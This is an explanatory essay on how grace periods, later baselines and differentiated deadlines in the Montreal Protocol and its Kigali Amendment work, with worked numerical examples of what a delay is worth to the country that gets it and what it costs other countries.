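# Grace periods and later deadlines as inducements to join environmental treaties

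## What is a grace period in a treaty, and why would states offer one?

A grace period in a treaty is a period during which a state is party to the agreement but not yet bound by some of its obligations. Negotiators of environmental treaties have granted such periods mostly to developing countries. The best-known case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments agreed to cut and eventually end the production and use of gases that damage the ozone layer. Developing countries got ten more years than the others. In October 2016, at Kigali in Rwanda, the parties extended the Protocol to another family of gases and gave ten countries, including India, a later timetable than the rest of the developing world. A differentiated schedule is a timetable that sets different baselines, start dates or reduction steps for different groups of states within one treaty.

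### Consent and free riding

No state has to join a treaty. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties, a "party" is a state that has consented to a treaty already in force for it. A treaty creates no obligations for any other state, called a "third State", unless that state agrees. States offered concessions can still stay out. Iran, Iraq and Qatar are among the ten countries with the later Kigali timetable, yet allAfrica's *Rwanda*, a news report of November 2026, listed them among the 22 parties to the Montreal Protocol that had not ratified the Kigali Amendment, while the other 176 had.

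A government may want a problem solved and still prefer to stay out of the treaty that solves it. The ozone layer, for example, protects every country, including those that do nothing to preserve it. Suppose there are 20 similar countries, and giving up ozone-depleting gases costs each one 5 units a year but brings every country, itself included, a benefit of 1 unit. If all 20 act, each receives 20, pays 5 and comes out 15 ahead. If one stays out while the others act, it receives 19 and pays nothing. Economists call this free riding, which means enjoying a shared good while others bear its cost. Every government has the same incentive to stay out, but if they all do, each ends up with zero.

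Ostrana's participation would be worth 19 units a year to the other 19 states together, but it would leave Ostrana 4 units worse off than staying out. If the others gave Ostrana anything between 4 and 19 units, every state would be better off than if Ostrana stayed out. This transfer is a side payment, meaning anything of value, such as money, technology or time, given to a state so that it will join or accept an agreement. But a side payment to one reluctant state gives the others a reason to be reluctant too. The alternative is to use threats, and the Montreal Protocol did that as well, by restricting trade with states outside it.

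If the 19 offer Ostrana ten years' grace, it receives 19 units a year during that time and pays nothing, exactly as if it had stayed out, except that it now free-rides with the members' permission. In the eleventh year it faces the original bargain of paying 5 to gain 1 for itself, so the delay persuades it to join only if something will have changed by then, or if membership brings other advantages. Negotiators usually hope that substitutes will have become cheaper. edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*, a news report from when the first limits took hold in developing countries, explained the Montreal grace period in those terms, saying that the countries needed time to find money and bring in alternative technologies.

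### Three families of gases

Ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the early 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, could thin this ozone. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. More ultraviolet light at the ground causes more skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops and marine life. According to *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, a 1985 convention called for research and monitoring but required no cuts. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and took effect in January 1989, with limits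 on some CFCs and on halons, a related group of fire-fighting gases.

Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). The added hydrogen makes most HCFC molecules break up lower in the atmosphere, so less chlorine reaches the ozone layer. *Strengthening the Montreal Protocol* (Kaniaru, Shende and colleagues, 2007) describes HCFCs as short-term substitutes, and the parties placed them under control too in 1992. Next came hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone but do trap heat, some of them thousands of times more strongly than the same weight of carbon dioxide. According to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that services the Protocol, HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016, mainly because HFCs were replacing CFCs and HCFCs and because people were buying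 more cooling appliances. Without the Kigali Amendment, annual HFC emissions were projected to rise from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050.

So a country that obeyed the Protocol could face three transitions in a row, each with its own deadline. The effort to protect the ozone layer has gone well. By November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), put the greatest loss of ozone in the 2025 Antarctic hole at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. A single season is weak evidence, since the hole also varies with the weather over Antarctica.

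### How the limits count

The Protocol limits how much a country produces and consumes, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1* gives the treaty's definitions of both terms. Production is the amount made, minus what the country destroys by approved methods and what its factories use up entirely as raw material for other chemicals. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. If Ostrana makes 80 tonnes, turns 10 of them into other chemicals, imports 50 and exports 20, its production is 70 tonnes and its consumption is 100. Gas sealed inside a finished product does not count, so importing new refrigerators adds nothing to a country's consumption. Consumption also differs from emissions, because much of the gas escapes years later, when equipment leaks or is scrapped.

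A limit is a percentage of the country's baseline, which is its level of production or consumption, usually averaged over named years. The first binding step is the freeze, after which the country may not exceed its baseline. The limit then falls, either to zero in a phase-out, as for CFCs and HCFCs, or to a small share of the baseline in a phase-down, as for HFCs.

### Four ways to give a country more time

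Suppose Ostrana consumes 100 tonnes in the treaty's first year and, without controls, would add 10 tonnes every year. Ordinary parties take their average consumption in years 1 to 3 as a baseline, freeze consumption at that level in year 4, halve it in year 8 and stop in year 12. Under these rules, Ostrana's baseline is 110 tonnes.

Negotiators could give Ostrana a later start by moving every deadline back ten years. But by year 13 it consumes 220 tonnes, so if its baseline is still 110, the "freeze" in year 14 requires it to halve its use at once. A later baseline avoids this sudden cut. If the baseline is the average of years 11 to 13, Ostrana freezes at 210 tonnes. Each later limit is a percentage of the baseline, so each allows nearly twice as much gas as it would with a baseline of 110. Because the baseline years are known in advance, Ostrana also has a reason to use more gas during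 them.

A milder concession is to allow more time between reductions. Ostrana freezes its consumption in year 4 with everyone else, but halves it in year 12 and ends it in year 20. Lastly, the parties can promise to review the freeze before it takes effect and perhaps postpone it, say by two years. The table gives the most Ostrana may consume in total from year 4 until its consumption reaches zero.

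| Ostrana's terms | Baseline (tonnes) | Freeze | Half | Zero | Total from year 4 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary schedule | 110 | year 4 | year 8 | year 12 | 660 |
| Longer steps only | 110 | year 4 | year 12 | year 20 | 1,320 |
| Later start, old baseline | 110 | year 14 | year 18 | year 22 | 2,410 |
| Later start, later baseline | 210 | year 14 | year 18 | year 22 | 3,010 |
| The same, freeze deferred by two years | 210 | year 16 | year 18 | year 22 | 3,060 |

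Most of the difference comes from the ten years before any limit applies, which account for 1,750 tonnes. The deferral adds little here because it delays only the freeze, not the later steps.

The ozone agreements use all four devices, usually in combination. The ten-year delay of 1987 was a later start, and the current text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* pairs it with later baseline years. Article 5 is the provision for developing countries, and those entitled to its schedule are called Article 5 parties. All others are non-Article 5 parties. For HFCs, most non-Article 5 parties have 17 years between their first limit and their last, and most Article 5 parties have 21. The deferral clause was agreed at Kigali. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2* provides for a technology review four or five years before 2028, when the ten later countries are due to freeze, to consider letting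 them wait two more years. The review appeared in 2024. In response, the parties asked their experts for an updated report in 2026 and, in *Decision XXXVI/10*, granted no deferral.

### What extra time is not

States can also ease a treaty's burden in other ways, which people often confuse with grace periods. The most obvious is funding. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which non-Article 5 parties pay for, covers the agreed extra costs of compliance in Article 5 parties. In November 2026 the parties agreed on US$695 million for 2027–2029. Contributing governments have to budget for that money, whereas granting a ten-year grace period requires no such spending.

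Unlike a grace period, a weaker final target is a lasting concession. Under the Kigali Amendment, non-Article 5 parties must cut HFCs to 15 per cent of their baseline, while most Article 5 parties have more time and may keep 20 per cent indefinitely. The other ten Article 5 parties have even longer, until 2047, but must also reach 15 per cent. The percentages cannot be compared directly in tonnes because the baselines come from different years and use different formulas.

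A permanent exemption takes some use of a substance out of the limits altogether. For example, the amounts of methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting fumigant, that countries use for quarantine and for treating goods before shipment do not count towards their limits, and this rule has no end date. Other exemptions are temporary but renewable. At Kigali, hot countries obtained one for certain kinds of air conditioner, which lasts four years at first and can be extended after expert review. However, gas under the exemption does not qualify for money from the Multilateral Fund while the exemption lasts.

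A state in its grace period has an obligation that will take effect on a set date, unlike a state with no obligation. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, set emission targets for developed countries and none for developing ones. Huggins and Karim (2016), in *Shifting Traction*, treat that difference in substantive obligations as a feature that the later Paris Agreement did not keep. Developing countries under Kyoto had no date on which a target would begin to bind them, whereas an Article 5 party to the Montreal Protocol has one from the day it joins. In the meantime, the Article 5 party must report its figures and, for CFCs, stay below a ceiling per head of population.

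### The puzzle

States that grant a delay pay nothing when they sign, which is much of its appeal in a negotiation. But during the delay the recipient goes on releasing the gas, and the industry that uses it may grow. Kaniaru and colleagues describe this happening with HCFCs. Under the rules in force in 2007, developing countries could expand output until 2016, when it would be frozen at 2015 levels. In 1998 the Protocol's experts had forecast 163,000 tonnes of HCFCs for 2015, but by 2007 one country alone had capacity for more than 300,000 tonnes a year. Kaniaru and colleagues blame the late baseline only in part, and also cite fast economic growth, the transfer of old technology and a carbon-credit scheme that in effect subsidised the factories. The parties have since brought the freeze forward to 2013 and the baseline years to 2009–2010.

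Growth during a grace period can also make the later transition more expensive for donors. Before Kigali, the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel compared the proposed HFC timetables for Article 5 parties. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, it estimated that the North American proposal would avoid emissions equivalent to 75,850 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050 and cost the Multilateral Fund between US$3.4 billion and US$5.3 billion. India's proposal, with its later dates, would avoid 26,130 million tonnes and cost between US$9.3 billion and US$14.2 billion. These figures are rough, because the panel counted the cost of converting factories but left out items such as training, and it had not studied the effect of late baselines. Still, it makes sense that later dates would cost more, because a longer wait leaves more plants to convert at the donors' expense.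 The Kigali terms explicitly link later deadlines to wider support, since factory capacity installed up to the start of 2024 can qualify in the ten later countries, compared with the start of 2020 for other Article 5 parties.

Whether a delay is worth offering depends on what the recipient would have done without it. If Ostrana would have joined on ordinary terms, a ten-year grace period with a later baseline would let it consume 2,350 tonnes more than it would have under those terms. If it would have stayed out, joining with the delay would cut its consumption between years 4 and 21 from 3,870 tonnes to 3,010, and save at least 310 tonnes a year from year 22. The other governments have to decide without knowing whether Ostrana would join anyway, and Ostrana has a strong incentive to appear unwilling.

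## How did the Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay work?

Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol sets a general test for eligibility instead of listing countries. Any developing country that met the test could follow the later schedule, so no government had to pretend to be reluctant to join in order to get it. The drawback was that countries that would have joined anyway also got the delay.

### Who qualified

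To qualify for the delay, a party had to be a developing country and consume less than 0.3 kilograms per head a year of the substances in Annex A, the Protocol's first list of controlled chemicals, which covers five CFCs and three halons. The kilograms are weighted by multiplying the quantity of each substance by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage it does to the ozone layer relative to the same weight of CFC-11. CFC-12 has a potential of 1 and halon-1301 has a potential of 10, so a country of 50 million people reached the threshold with 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 a year or 1,500 tonnes of halon-1301.

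The Protocol does not define a developing country, so at their first meeting, in 1989, the parties adopted a list, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) reprints. It has more than a hundred names, including China, India, South Korea, Romania and Saudi Arabia. A listed country still had to submit complete figures showing that its consumption was below 0.3 kilograms per head. Based on the figures available in 1991, the parties temporarily classified Bahrain, Malta, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as outside Article 5. A developing country over the limit could still qualify later if its consumption fell below it before 1 January 1999.

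### What the delay covered

The original text, published in the Official Journal of the European Communities as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), set three steps for CFCs. Ordinary parties had to freeze consumption at its 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. Article 5 parties could take each step ten years later, with the freeze in July 1999 and the final cut in July 2008. No party had yet agreed to give up CFCs altogether, so a developing country that signed in 1987 was accepting a 50 per cent cut two decades away.

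The ten years ran from the dates in the treaty regardless of when a country joined, so a government gained no extra time by waiting to ratify. One that ratified in mid-1989 had ten years before its freeze, and one that ratified in mid-1998 had one year.

Some duties applied from the start. Article 5 parties could not let their consumption of Annex A substances rise above 0.3 kilograms per head. An amendment agreed in 1990, which took effect in August 1992 for the parties that had ratified it, added a ceiling of 0.2 kilograms per head for the chemicals in Annex B (further CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and the solvent methyl chloroform). Article 5 parties also had to apply the trade measures against non-parties during their grace period. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Implications Of Becoming Or Not Becoming A Party* (2000), a guide for governments still outside the treaty, parties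 had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993.

### How the baseline worked

Ordinary parties measured their CFC cuts against a single past year, 1986. An Article 5 party used its average consumption over 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per head, whichever was lower. In the Ozone Secretariat's current text, the baseline for Annex B substances is average consumption over 1998 to 2000 or 0.2 kilograms per head, whichever is lower.

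The per-head alternative mattered only to countries near or above the ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per head. If a party stayed within the ceiling in all three years, its average did too, so the average set its baseline. If a party exceeded the ceiling, or joined late after consuming more than that in those years, the alternative kept the excess out of its later allowance.

Article 5 at first had a baseline only for consumption, which would have caused trouble for developing countries that made CFCs and sold some to their neighbours. A country that produced 12,000 tonnes a year and exported 4,000 would have had a consumption baseline of 8,000 tonnes. If that figure had also capped its production, the freeze would have forced it to give up the exports. In *Decision VII/9* (1995), the parties agreed to calculate a separate production baseline over the same years, citing, among other reasons, the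 need to avoid a monopoly in supplying Article 5 parties. They also agreed that no party should install new capacity for making Annex A or Annex B substances after 7 December 1995, which limited how far a producer could expand during its baseline years.

### Basic domestic needs

Article 5 parties could delay only "in order to meet" their "basic domestic needs". The negotiators did not define this phrase, but they presumably meant it to stop companies from moving to developing countries to make CFC refrigerators and spray cans for the rest of the world. In 1989 the parties agreed in *Decision I/12C* that the phrase did not allow a country to expand its production of goods containing controlled substances in order to supply other countries. The one-sentence decision gives no baseline year for measuring an expansion, so it would have been hard to enforce.

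It also dealt only with products and left open whether one developing country could sell the chemicals themselves to another. ECOLEX's *Decision VI/14B* (1994) records that in October 1994 the parties asked a working group whether the term needed clarifying or amending. The 1995 decision let Article 5 parties supply one another, so "domestic" needs now included those of other developing countries. Production for this purpose had no limit until the suppliers' own first controls took effect, and had to stay within their limits afterwards.

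Many developing countries made no CFCs, and a right to go on using them would have been worth little if every factory in the developed world had closed. Non-Article 5 parties could therefore produce more than they consumed, provided that the surplus went to Article 5 parties. Take a developed country that made 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986. The 1987 text let it exceed its production limit by 10 per cent of 1986 output at the first two steps and by 15 per cent at the third, so its ceilings would have been 110,000, 90,000 and 65,000 tonnes. (The extra could also cover transfers of production between parties to save costs.)

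The parties kept the allowance to produce for Article 5 parties when they turned the reduction into a phase-out. From 1996 the same country could consume no new CFCs, apart from agreed essential uses, but could still make up to 15,000 tonnes a year for Article 5 parties. These exports counted towards the importing country's consumption, not the producer's.

In 1999 the parties replaced the flat percentage with a limit based on past production. The amended text of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) set each producer's limit at the average amount it had made for developing countries in 1995 to 1997, falling to 80 per cent of that average in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005, 15 per cent in 2007 and zero in 2010. A producer with an average of 8,000 tonnes could make 4,000 in 2005 and 1,200 in 2007.

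The allowance prevented shortages. In 2005 the parties recalled, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/12*, that their experts had found no evidence of a CFC shortage and no rise in bulk prices in developing countries. They added that this might be holding back alternatives. Cheap CFCs do make substitutes harder to sell, but the decision contains no estimate of the effect's size. The parties urged developed countries to obtain a written statement from each prospective buyer that it needed the CFCs and that the purchase would not put it over its own limits.

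### What if the money did not come?

In the 1987 text, the parties promised only to "facilitate" access to substitutes and the provision of aid, credits and guarantees to developing countries. Duval (1999), in *The Future of the Montreal Protocol*, a legal study of the treaty's finances, notes that this created no mechanism for delivering aid. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) contains the replacement terms, under which the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, with contributions additional to other aid, and undertook to transfer the best available substitutes to Article 5 parties on fair and favourable terms.

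They also wrote the connection between money and compliance into Article 5 itself. Under paragraph 5, developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations, and their actual performance, "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the financial and technological promises. This could be read as a condition, so that a country that got no money would owe no cuts. The following paragraphs provide something more limited:

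1. A party that has taken "all practicable steps" and still cannot comply, because the finance or technology has been inadequate, may notify the Secretariat in writing.
2. The Secretariat sends the notice to all parties, who must consider it at their next meeting and decide on "appropriate action".
3. Until that meeting, nobody may use the non-compliance procedure against the country. Under this procedure a committee of parties examines a suspected breach and recommends what to do about it. The meeting may extend the protection.

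The meeting might respond with more money or a later deadline, but the text does not entitle the country to either. Paragraph 4 sets out a similar procedure for a country that cannot get enough of the controlled substances before its limits begin.

Duval reads the provision more generously, so that the non-compliance procedure does not apply at all when inadequate support causes the failure. That would make the provision a developing country's best option, since the country stays in the treaty and the donors must discuss the money. But paragraph 7 grants only temporary protection, which the meeting of the parties can decline to extend. The notice is better understood as a way to force a discussion, during which the country is immune from the procedure.

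A state's other options were weaker. Duval notes that it could withdraw, but only after four years and with a further year's notice, and it would then face the trade measures against non-parties. Under the general law of treaties, it could treat a donor's failure to pay as a serious breach, but could then suspend the Protocol only in its relations with that donor. Duval thinks the loss of promised finance might also count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which would justify leaving the Protocol altogether.

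The United States maintained that donors were not legally obliged to contribute. Duval argues that they were, because under the London text contributions from non-Article 5 parties "shall" finance the Fund, whereas contributions from other parties "shall be encouraged". The second phrase would be odd if both kinds were voluntary. Donors pledged US$393 million for 1991 to 1994, but by October 1994 the Fund had received US$216 million and paid out only US$25 million of it. India threatened to leave. Officials blamed slow project approval as well as late contributions.

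### Why the gap often exceeded ten years

The London meeting of 1990 also changed the dates from which the ten years were counted. The parties agreed to end consumption of CFCs and halons by 2000 and of methyl chloroform by 2005, so developing countries covered by Article 5 would have to stop by 2010 and 2015. Two years later, in Copenhagen, the parties moved the ordinary deadlines up to 1994 for halons and 1996 for CFCs and methyl chloroform. If the delay had automatically followed these new deadlines, the Article 5 countries would have had to stop consuming halons by 2004 and the other two by 2006.

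The parties had added a proviso to Article 5 under which changes to the London schedule would apply to Article 5 parties only after a review of their situation, including how much finance and technology they had received. The review was due by 1995, and in December of that year the parties decided to keep counting the ten years from the London dates. The table shows the first year in which each limit is zero.

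| Substance | Non-Article 5 parties | Article 5 parties | Gap (years) | Origin of the Article 5 date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halons | 1994 | 2010 | 16 | London date of 2000, plus ten |
| CFCs | 1996 | 2010 | 14 | London date of 2000, plus ten |
| Methyl chloroform | 1996 | 2015 | 19 | London date of 2005, plus ten |
| Methyl bromide | 2005 | 2015 | 10 | separate decision |
| HCFCs | 2020, with 0.5% of baseline for servicing until 2030 | 2030, with an average of 2.5% for servicing and a few other uses until 2040 | 10 | separate decision |

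Parties can allow essential or critical uses after most of these dates. The wide gaps in the first three rows arose because developed countries moved faster than they had promised in 1990. Developing countries' deadlines were not pushed back, and their obligations had become much heavier than in the 1987 text, as a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 2008 had become a complete stop by 2010.

The automatic delay covered only Annexes A and B. For methyl bromide and HCFCs, which came under control in 1992, Article 5 required the parties to set separate base years, reduction steps and final dates for developing countries. They first chose 2040 as the final date for HCFCs, and brought it forward in 2007. The parties allowed no delay for hydrobromofluorocarbons, a minor family, which every party had to phase out by 1996.

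### A worked example

A hypothetical country of 50 million people imports all its CFCs and uses no halons. Weighted by ozone-depleting potential, it consumed 4,000 tonnes in 1986, 9,000 in 1995, 10,000 in 1996 and 11,000 in 1997. Its ceiling is 0.3 kilograms per person, or 15,000 tonnes, so it qualifies for the delay. Its baseline is its average consumption from 1995 to 1997, 10,000 tonnes, because that is lower than the ceiling.

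The country's CFC consumption lawfully keeps growing by 1,000 tonnes a year, reaching a rate of 13,000 tonnes a year in the first half of 1999. The freeze on 1 July 1999 therefore requires an immediate cut of 23 per cent. After that, the country's limits follow the London schedule with ten years added to each date. One period in the schedule lasts 18 months because the parties were switching from July-to-June years to calendar years.

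| Period | Share of baseline | Limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 to June 2000 | 100% | 10,000 |
| July 2000 to June 2001 | 100% | 10,000 |
| July 2001 to December 2002 (18 months) | 150% | 15,000 |
| 2003 and 2004 | 100% | 10,000 a year |
| 2005 and 2006 | 50% | 5,000 a year |
| 2007 to 2009 | 15% | 1,500 a year |
| From 2010 | 0% | 0 |

The limits add up to 69,500 tonnes. If the country had been held to the same percentages of its 1986 consumption, like an ordinary party, the total would have been 27,800 tonnes. The 1995 decision also raised the total. If the ten years had been added to the faster Copenhagen schedule instead, the country would have had to cut to 25 per cent of its baseline in 2004 and to zero in 2006, for a total of 50,000 tonnes.

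If a country with the same population had consumed 14,000, 16,000 and 18,000 tonnes in the baseline years, its average would have been 16,000 tonnes. Its baseline would still have been 15,000 tonnes, and it would have exceeded the per-head ceiling in 1996 and 1997.

Developed countries had to stop consuming new CFCs at the start of 1996. From then until the end of 2009, the country in the example could lawfully consume 109,000 tonnes, 39,500 before its freeze and 69,500 after it.

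## What is a delay worth to the country that gets it?

For the country in the example, the right to use 109,000 tonnes of CFCs after developed countries had stopped was worth what it saved by not having to stop earlier. The saving comes from converting to other gases more cheaply and from using the old equipment in the meantime. A later baseline also gives the country a larger allowance once the limits begin. The figures for Ostrana below are illustrative and in arbitrary units of money.

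### A cheaper conversion

Suppose it would cost Ostrana C to convert all its factories and equipment today. Waiting makes the bill smaller for two reasons. Ostrana can invest the money at a return of r a year, so a later payment costs it less in today's money. The price of conversion may also fall by g a year as manufacturers elsewhere gain experience and build larger plants. If Ostrana waits T years, its bill in today's money is C × e^(−(r+g)T), where e is about 2.718 and compounds the two rates continuously. The delay therefore saves:

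C(1 − e^(−(r+g)T))

With a cost of 100, a discount rate of 5 per cent, a price that falls 5 per cent a year and a ten-year delay, Ostrana saves 63. Discounting alone saves 39, and the falling price saves the other 24.

Supporters of the Montreal grace period expected substitutes to get cheaper. According to Andersen, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, Mostafa Tolba, then head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), justified the delay by arguing that developing countries had caused little of the damage to the ozone layer and would pay less once developed countries were making substitutes on a large scale.

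A delay lets a country wait for substitutes to become cheaper and for existing plants to wear out. Markandya (1990), in *The Costs to Developing Countries of Meeting the Terms of the Montreal*, estimated that more expensive substitutes would cost developing countries US$1.8 billion in present value over 1990–2008, or about US$150 million a year, which implies a discount rate of about 5 per cent. The cost could be much smaller, depending mainly on how quickly substitutes became cheaper, which nobody knew. Markandya put the greatest possible loss from closing CFC plants early at US$155 million and did not expect it for another ten years, so at 5 per cent it was worth roughly US$95 million in 1990.

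Prices fall only if somebody buys the substitutes first. According to IIASA (2017), an Austrian research institute, keeping the cost of the HFC phase-down low depends partly on regulating early enough to prompt technological development. In 1987 developed countries dominated the manufacture and use of ozone-depleting substances, so developing countries could wait for them to bring prices down. Andersen and colleagues estimate that industrialised Article 5 parties now supply about 90 per cent of the world's cooling equipment, and China alone about 80 per cent. If those countries wait, prices may not fall much for anyone. If g is zero, Ostrana's saving drops from 63 to 39.

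### Growth during the delay

If Ostrana's stock of equipment grows by n a year, there is more to convert at the end. The saving becomes:

C(1 − e^((n−r−g)T))

At 8 per cent growth, Ostrana saves only 18. Once the growth rate n exceeds r + g, delay makes the conversion more expensive, and at 12 per cent Ostrana pays 22 more than if it had converted at once. The formula assumes that if Ostrana had converted early, it could have installed new equipment for the substitute at no extra cost.

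Such growth rates were realistic. UNEP's *The Economic Implications for Developing Countries of the Montreal Protocol* (1990), which the New Delhi consultancy Development Alternatives prepared, put growth in India's CFC use at 20 per cent a year for room air conditioners and 25 per cent for industrial ones. These two uses took about half of India's CFCs. At 20 per cent for ten years, Ostrana's bill would be 272 in today's money instead of 100. *Adverse Implications of the Montreal Protocol Grace Period for Developing-Countries* warned that the cost of replacing CFCs was rising as countries put off doing so.

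Development Alternatives still advised developing countries to wait until substitutes had spread through industrial countries. Its costing assumed that developing countries would build no more CFC plants and would import any extra CFCs they needed. This limits the number of chemical plants to replace, but the number of refrigerators and air conditioners that use CFCs would keep growing.

### Using the old equipment meanwhile

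Ostrana also benefits each year from cheaper chemicals and from not having to pay extra for new equipment. Suppose this benefit, b, equals 4 per cent a year of what conversion would cost at the time. Another year's wait then pays as long as r + g + b is greater than n, so Ostrana gains from waiting at any growth rate below 14 per cent. The value of the whole delay is:

C(1 − e^((n−r−g)T)) × (1 + b/(r+g−n))

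The benefit can also be negative if the old equipment uses more electricity than the new. The last column of the table shows the benefit if the old equipment's extra running cost each year is 3 per cent of the conversion bill.

| Growth in equipment | Saving on conversion alone | Total if the old equipment is cheaper to use (b = 4%) | Total if it is dearer to use (b = −3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 88 | 44 |
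| 8% a year | 18 | 54 | −9 |
| 12% a year | −22 | 22 | −55 |

In 1990 there was a strong case that b was positive. Development Alternatives expected an early, forced change to disrupt industries that were just taking off. It cited production losses that had cut the growth of consumer-durable industries by 5 to 10 per cent or more, and expected slower growth to last at least ten years after substitutes came on the market. But it also thought growth would slow almost as soon as companies learned of the coming restrictions, because they would stop investing in a technology with an end date. A grace period could not prevent that part of the loss.

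Andersen and colleagues, who argue for a faster phase-down of HFCs, think grace periods now harm the countries that receive them. Newer air conditioners use less electricity, and the savings are greatest in hot countries with expensive power.

A grace period can leave a country worse off, even though its government is free to convert early, if the people who choose equipment do not pay its running costs or if buyers look only at the purchase price. Companies can then go on selling inefficient machines. Some companies do convert early. Andersen and colleagues report that makers of room air conditioners in China have moved to R-32, a cheaper and less warming HFC, far ahead of the Kigali timetable. Firstpost's *India's plan for reducing global warming gases would cost less* reported that the Indian manufacturer Godrej had spent about 360 million rupees to stop using HFCs in its refrigerators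 and 100 million on air conditioners, before any treaty required it.

### A later baseline

The Kigali Amendment sets baseline periods four years apart for its two groups of developing countries. If use grows 10 per cent a year, a baseline taken four years later is 1.1⁴, or 1.46, times as large.

Suppose the earlier baseline is 100 tonnes and the later one 146. If Ostrana may use its full baseline for ten years and 15 per cent of it after that, the later baseline allows 46 more tonnes a year for the first ten years and 7 more a year indefinitely. If each extra tonne is worth 0.1 units to Ostrana, the larger baseline is worth about 45 units at a 5 per cent discount rate, of which about 8 come from the permanent allowance. This total is not far below the 54 units that a ten-year delay is worth at 8 per cent growth. But the extra tonnes are worth nothing if substitutes become so cheap that Ostrana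 would not use them.

Fast growth therefore makes a later deadline less valuable, because the eventual conversion is more expensive, and a later baseline more valuable, because the baseline is more generous. A fast-growing country has more reason to bargain over its baseline years than over its deadlines.

The amounts at stake in the Kigali talks were large. In UNEP's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Twenty-Eighth* (2016), the Protocol's technical panel calculated baselines for developing countries under rival proposals. The North American proposal would have given them 836 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, and India's 2,417 million. Both would have let them keep 15 per cent of their baselines in the end, or 125 million tonnes a year under the first and 363 million under the second.

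### Time compared with cash

When donors pay for conversion through the Multilateral Fund, any saving or extra cost from a delay falls to them, while the recipient keeps the benefit of using the old equipment. A government whose industry is growing at 12 per cent may therefore want ten more years even though the delay raises the donors' total bill.

The panel estimated that India's plan, with its late freeze, would cost the Fund much more than the North American plan, but it probably overstated the difference. It used a single range of unit costs for each industry, such as US$11–15 per kilogram for fixed air conditioning, and did not allow for falling prices. It also warned that its figure for India's plan was relatively high because the plan left the reductions after the freeze to later negotiation. Discounting would narrow the difference further. If the Fund paid for India's plan ten years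 later than for the North American one, a 5 per cent discount rate would reduce the cost of India's plan to roughly US$5.7–8.7 billion, which is still more than the North American plan's US$3.4–5.3 billion.

Donors choosing between a delay and a payment need to compare the harm the delay does to other countries with the cost of a payment worth as much to the recipient. Hamada and Sunder (2004) point out in *The Roles of Transfers and Participation Constraints in Trade Negotiations* that transferring money itself uses up resources. Suppose donors spend 1.2 units to deliver 1 unit to Ostrana. Matching a delay worth 54 to Ostrana would then cost them about 65. If the delay leads to 1,000 extra tonnes of gas, and each tonne does 0.03 units of harm to other countries, the total harm is 30, which is less than the cost of the payment. If each tonne does 0.1 units of harm, the total is 100, which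 is more. The harm equals the cost of the payment at about 0.065 units a tonne.

A delay granted to a whole class of countries may also go to some that would have joined anyway. When half the recipients would have, the extra gas emitted per additional member doubles. Cash has the same problem if donors pay everyone, but donors can instead pay project by project and check each one.

Extra time did the least harm as an inducement when it went to countries that used little of the gas. Developing countries accounted for about 12 per cent of world CFC use in 1986, according to UNEP's 1990 study, although consumption was growing quickly in the largest of them. For HFCs, the comparison between time and money favours money. NRDC, an American environmental group that wanted an early freeze, estimated in its *Kigali HFC Update #1* that postponing the developing countries' freeze from 2021 to 2031 would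 add the equivalent of 23.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, with the first year of delay adding 1.3 billion tonnes and the last 3.4 billion. At the top of the panel's range, the Fund's whole bill for the North American schedule works out at about 22 US cents for each of those 23.6 billion tonnes. If a tonne does more than 22 cents of harm to other countries, paying the bill would have been cheaper than allowing the delay.

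The Fund does not cover every cost of conversion, so full compensation would cost more than 22 cents. *Cost estimates of the Kigali Amendment to phase-down hydrofluorocarbons*, a study led by Lena Höglund-Isaksson of IIASA, estimates that the agreement will remove 39 billion tonnes over 2018–2050, and that the most expensive tonne will cost less than €60 in most regions. At €60 for every tonne, the total would be €2.3 trillion. *The Social Costs of Hydrofluorocarbons* (Tan, Rennels and Parthum, 2024) values the amendment's climate benefits at US$37 trillion over its lifetime, or US$41 trillion with a faster phase-down. The two studies cover different periods, and estimates of climate damage depend heavily on the discount rate, but the benefits are more than ten times the cost.

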